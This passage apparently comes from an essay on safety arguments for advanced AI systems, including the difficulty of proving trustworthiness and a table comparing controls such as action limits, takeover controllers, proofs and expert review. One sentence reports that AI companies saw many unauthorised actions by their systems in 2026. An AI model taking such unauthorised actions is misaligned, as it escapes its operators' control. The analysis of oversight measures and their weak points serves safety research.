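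The evidence is much harder to get, because the developer has to show that good behaviour in tests will continue in situations unlike any test, which an open-ended system will keep creating. If the system goes on learning, the developer also has to show that its aims don't change, and earlier evidence may no longer describe it. People score tests of good behaviour by looking for misconduct they recognise, so these tests also depend partly on recognising the harm. The many unauthorised actions that AI companies reported in 2026 suggest that their systems at the time were far from meeting this standard.

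Trustworthiness does not prevent accidents. In the running example, if 15 of the 20 harmful outputs a day are accidental, a perfectly trustworthy system would still produce those 15. But it would tell its operators about any danger it noticed, and they could ask it to look for more. This would help a great deal with harms that the system understands and the auditors don't.

An original research system might occasionally help people recognise a harm that nobody yet has a concept for. Molina and Rowland discovered the threat to the ozone layer by asking what would eventually happen to CFCs, and the system could ask the same question about its own designs. Its originality, which makes its outputs hard to judge, might then help people judge them. But operators could believe its answers only if they already had good reason to trust it, and it could still miss the danger.

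The table compares the arguments across the three reasons a harm can go unrecognised.

| Argument | Known harm by a new route | Harm that the judge lacks the knowledge to assess | Harm that nobody has a concept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on actions | Strong if the route needs a forbidden action | Stops forbidden actions, but not people's use of a design | Stops forbidden actions, but not people's use of a design |
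| Simple controller that takes over | Strong if the switch can measure the danger | Works if a familiar measurement gives warning in time | Works only by luck, since nobody knows what to measure |
| Checked proofs | Strong if the developer can state the rule formally | Rules out invalid proofs, but not dangerous uses | Very weak, since nobody can state the rule |
| Narrow outputs | Strong, but rules out new designs | Strong if experts have vetted every option | Depends on how long people have used the options safely |
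| Delay and expert review | Good if tests reveal the result | Good if the right expert sees the output | Weak unless the concept appears during the delay |
| Limits on use | Reduces the damage unless the output spreads or people copy it | Reduces the damage unless the output spreads or people copy it | Reduces the damage unless the output spreads or people copy it |
| Inability | Weakens as the system becomes more capable | Weakens as the system becomes more capable, and does not cover accidents | Does not cover accidents with widely used products |
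| Trustworthiness | Prevents deliberate harm, if the developer can establish it | Prevents deliberate harm, and the system can report dangers it understands | Leaves accidents, unless the system discovers the danger itself |
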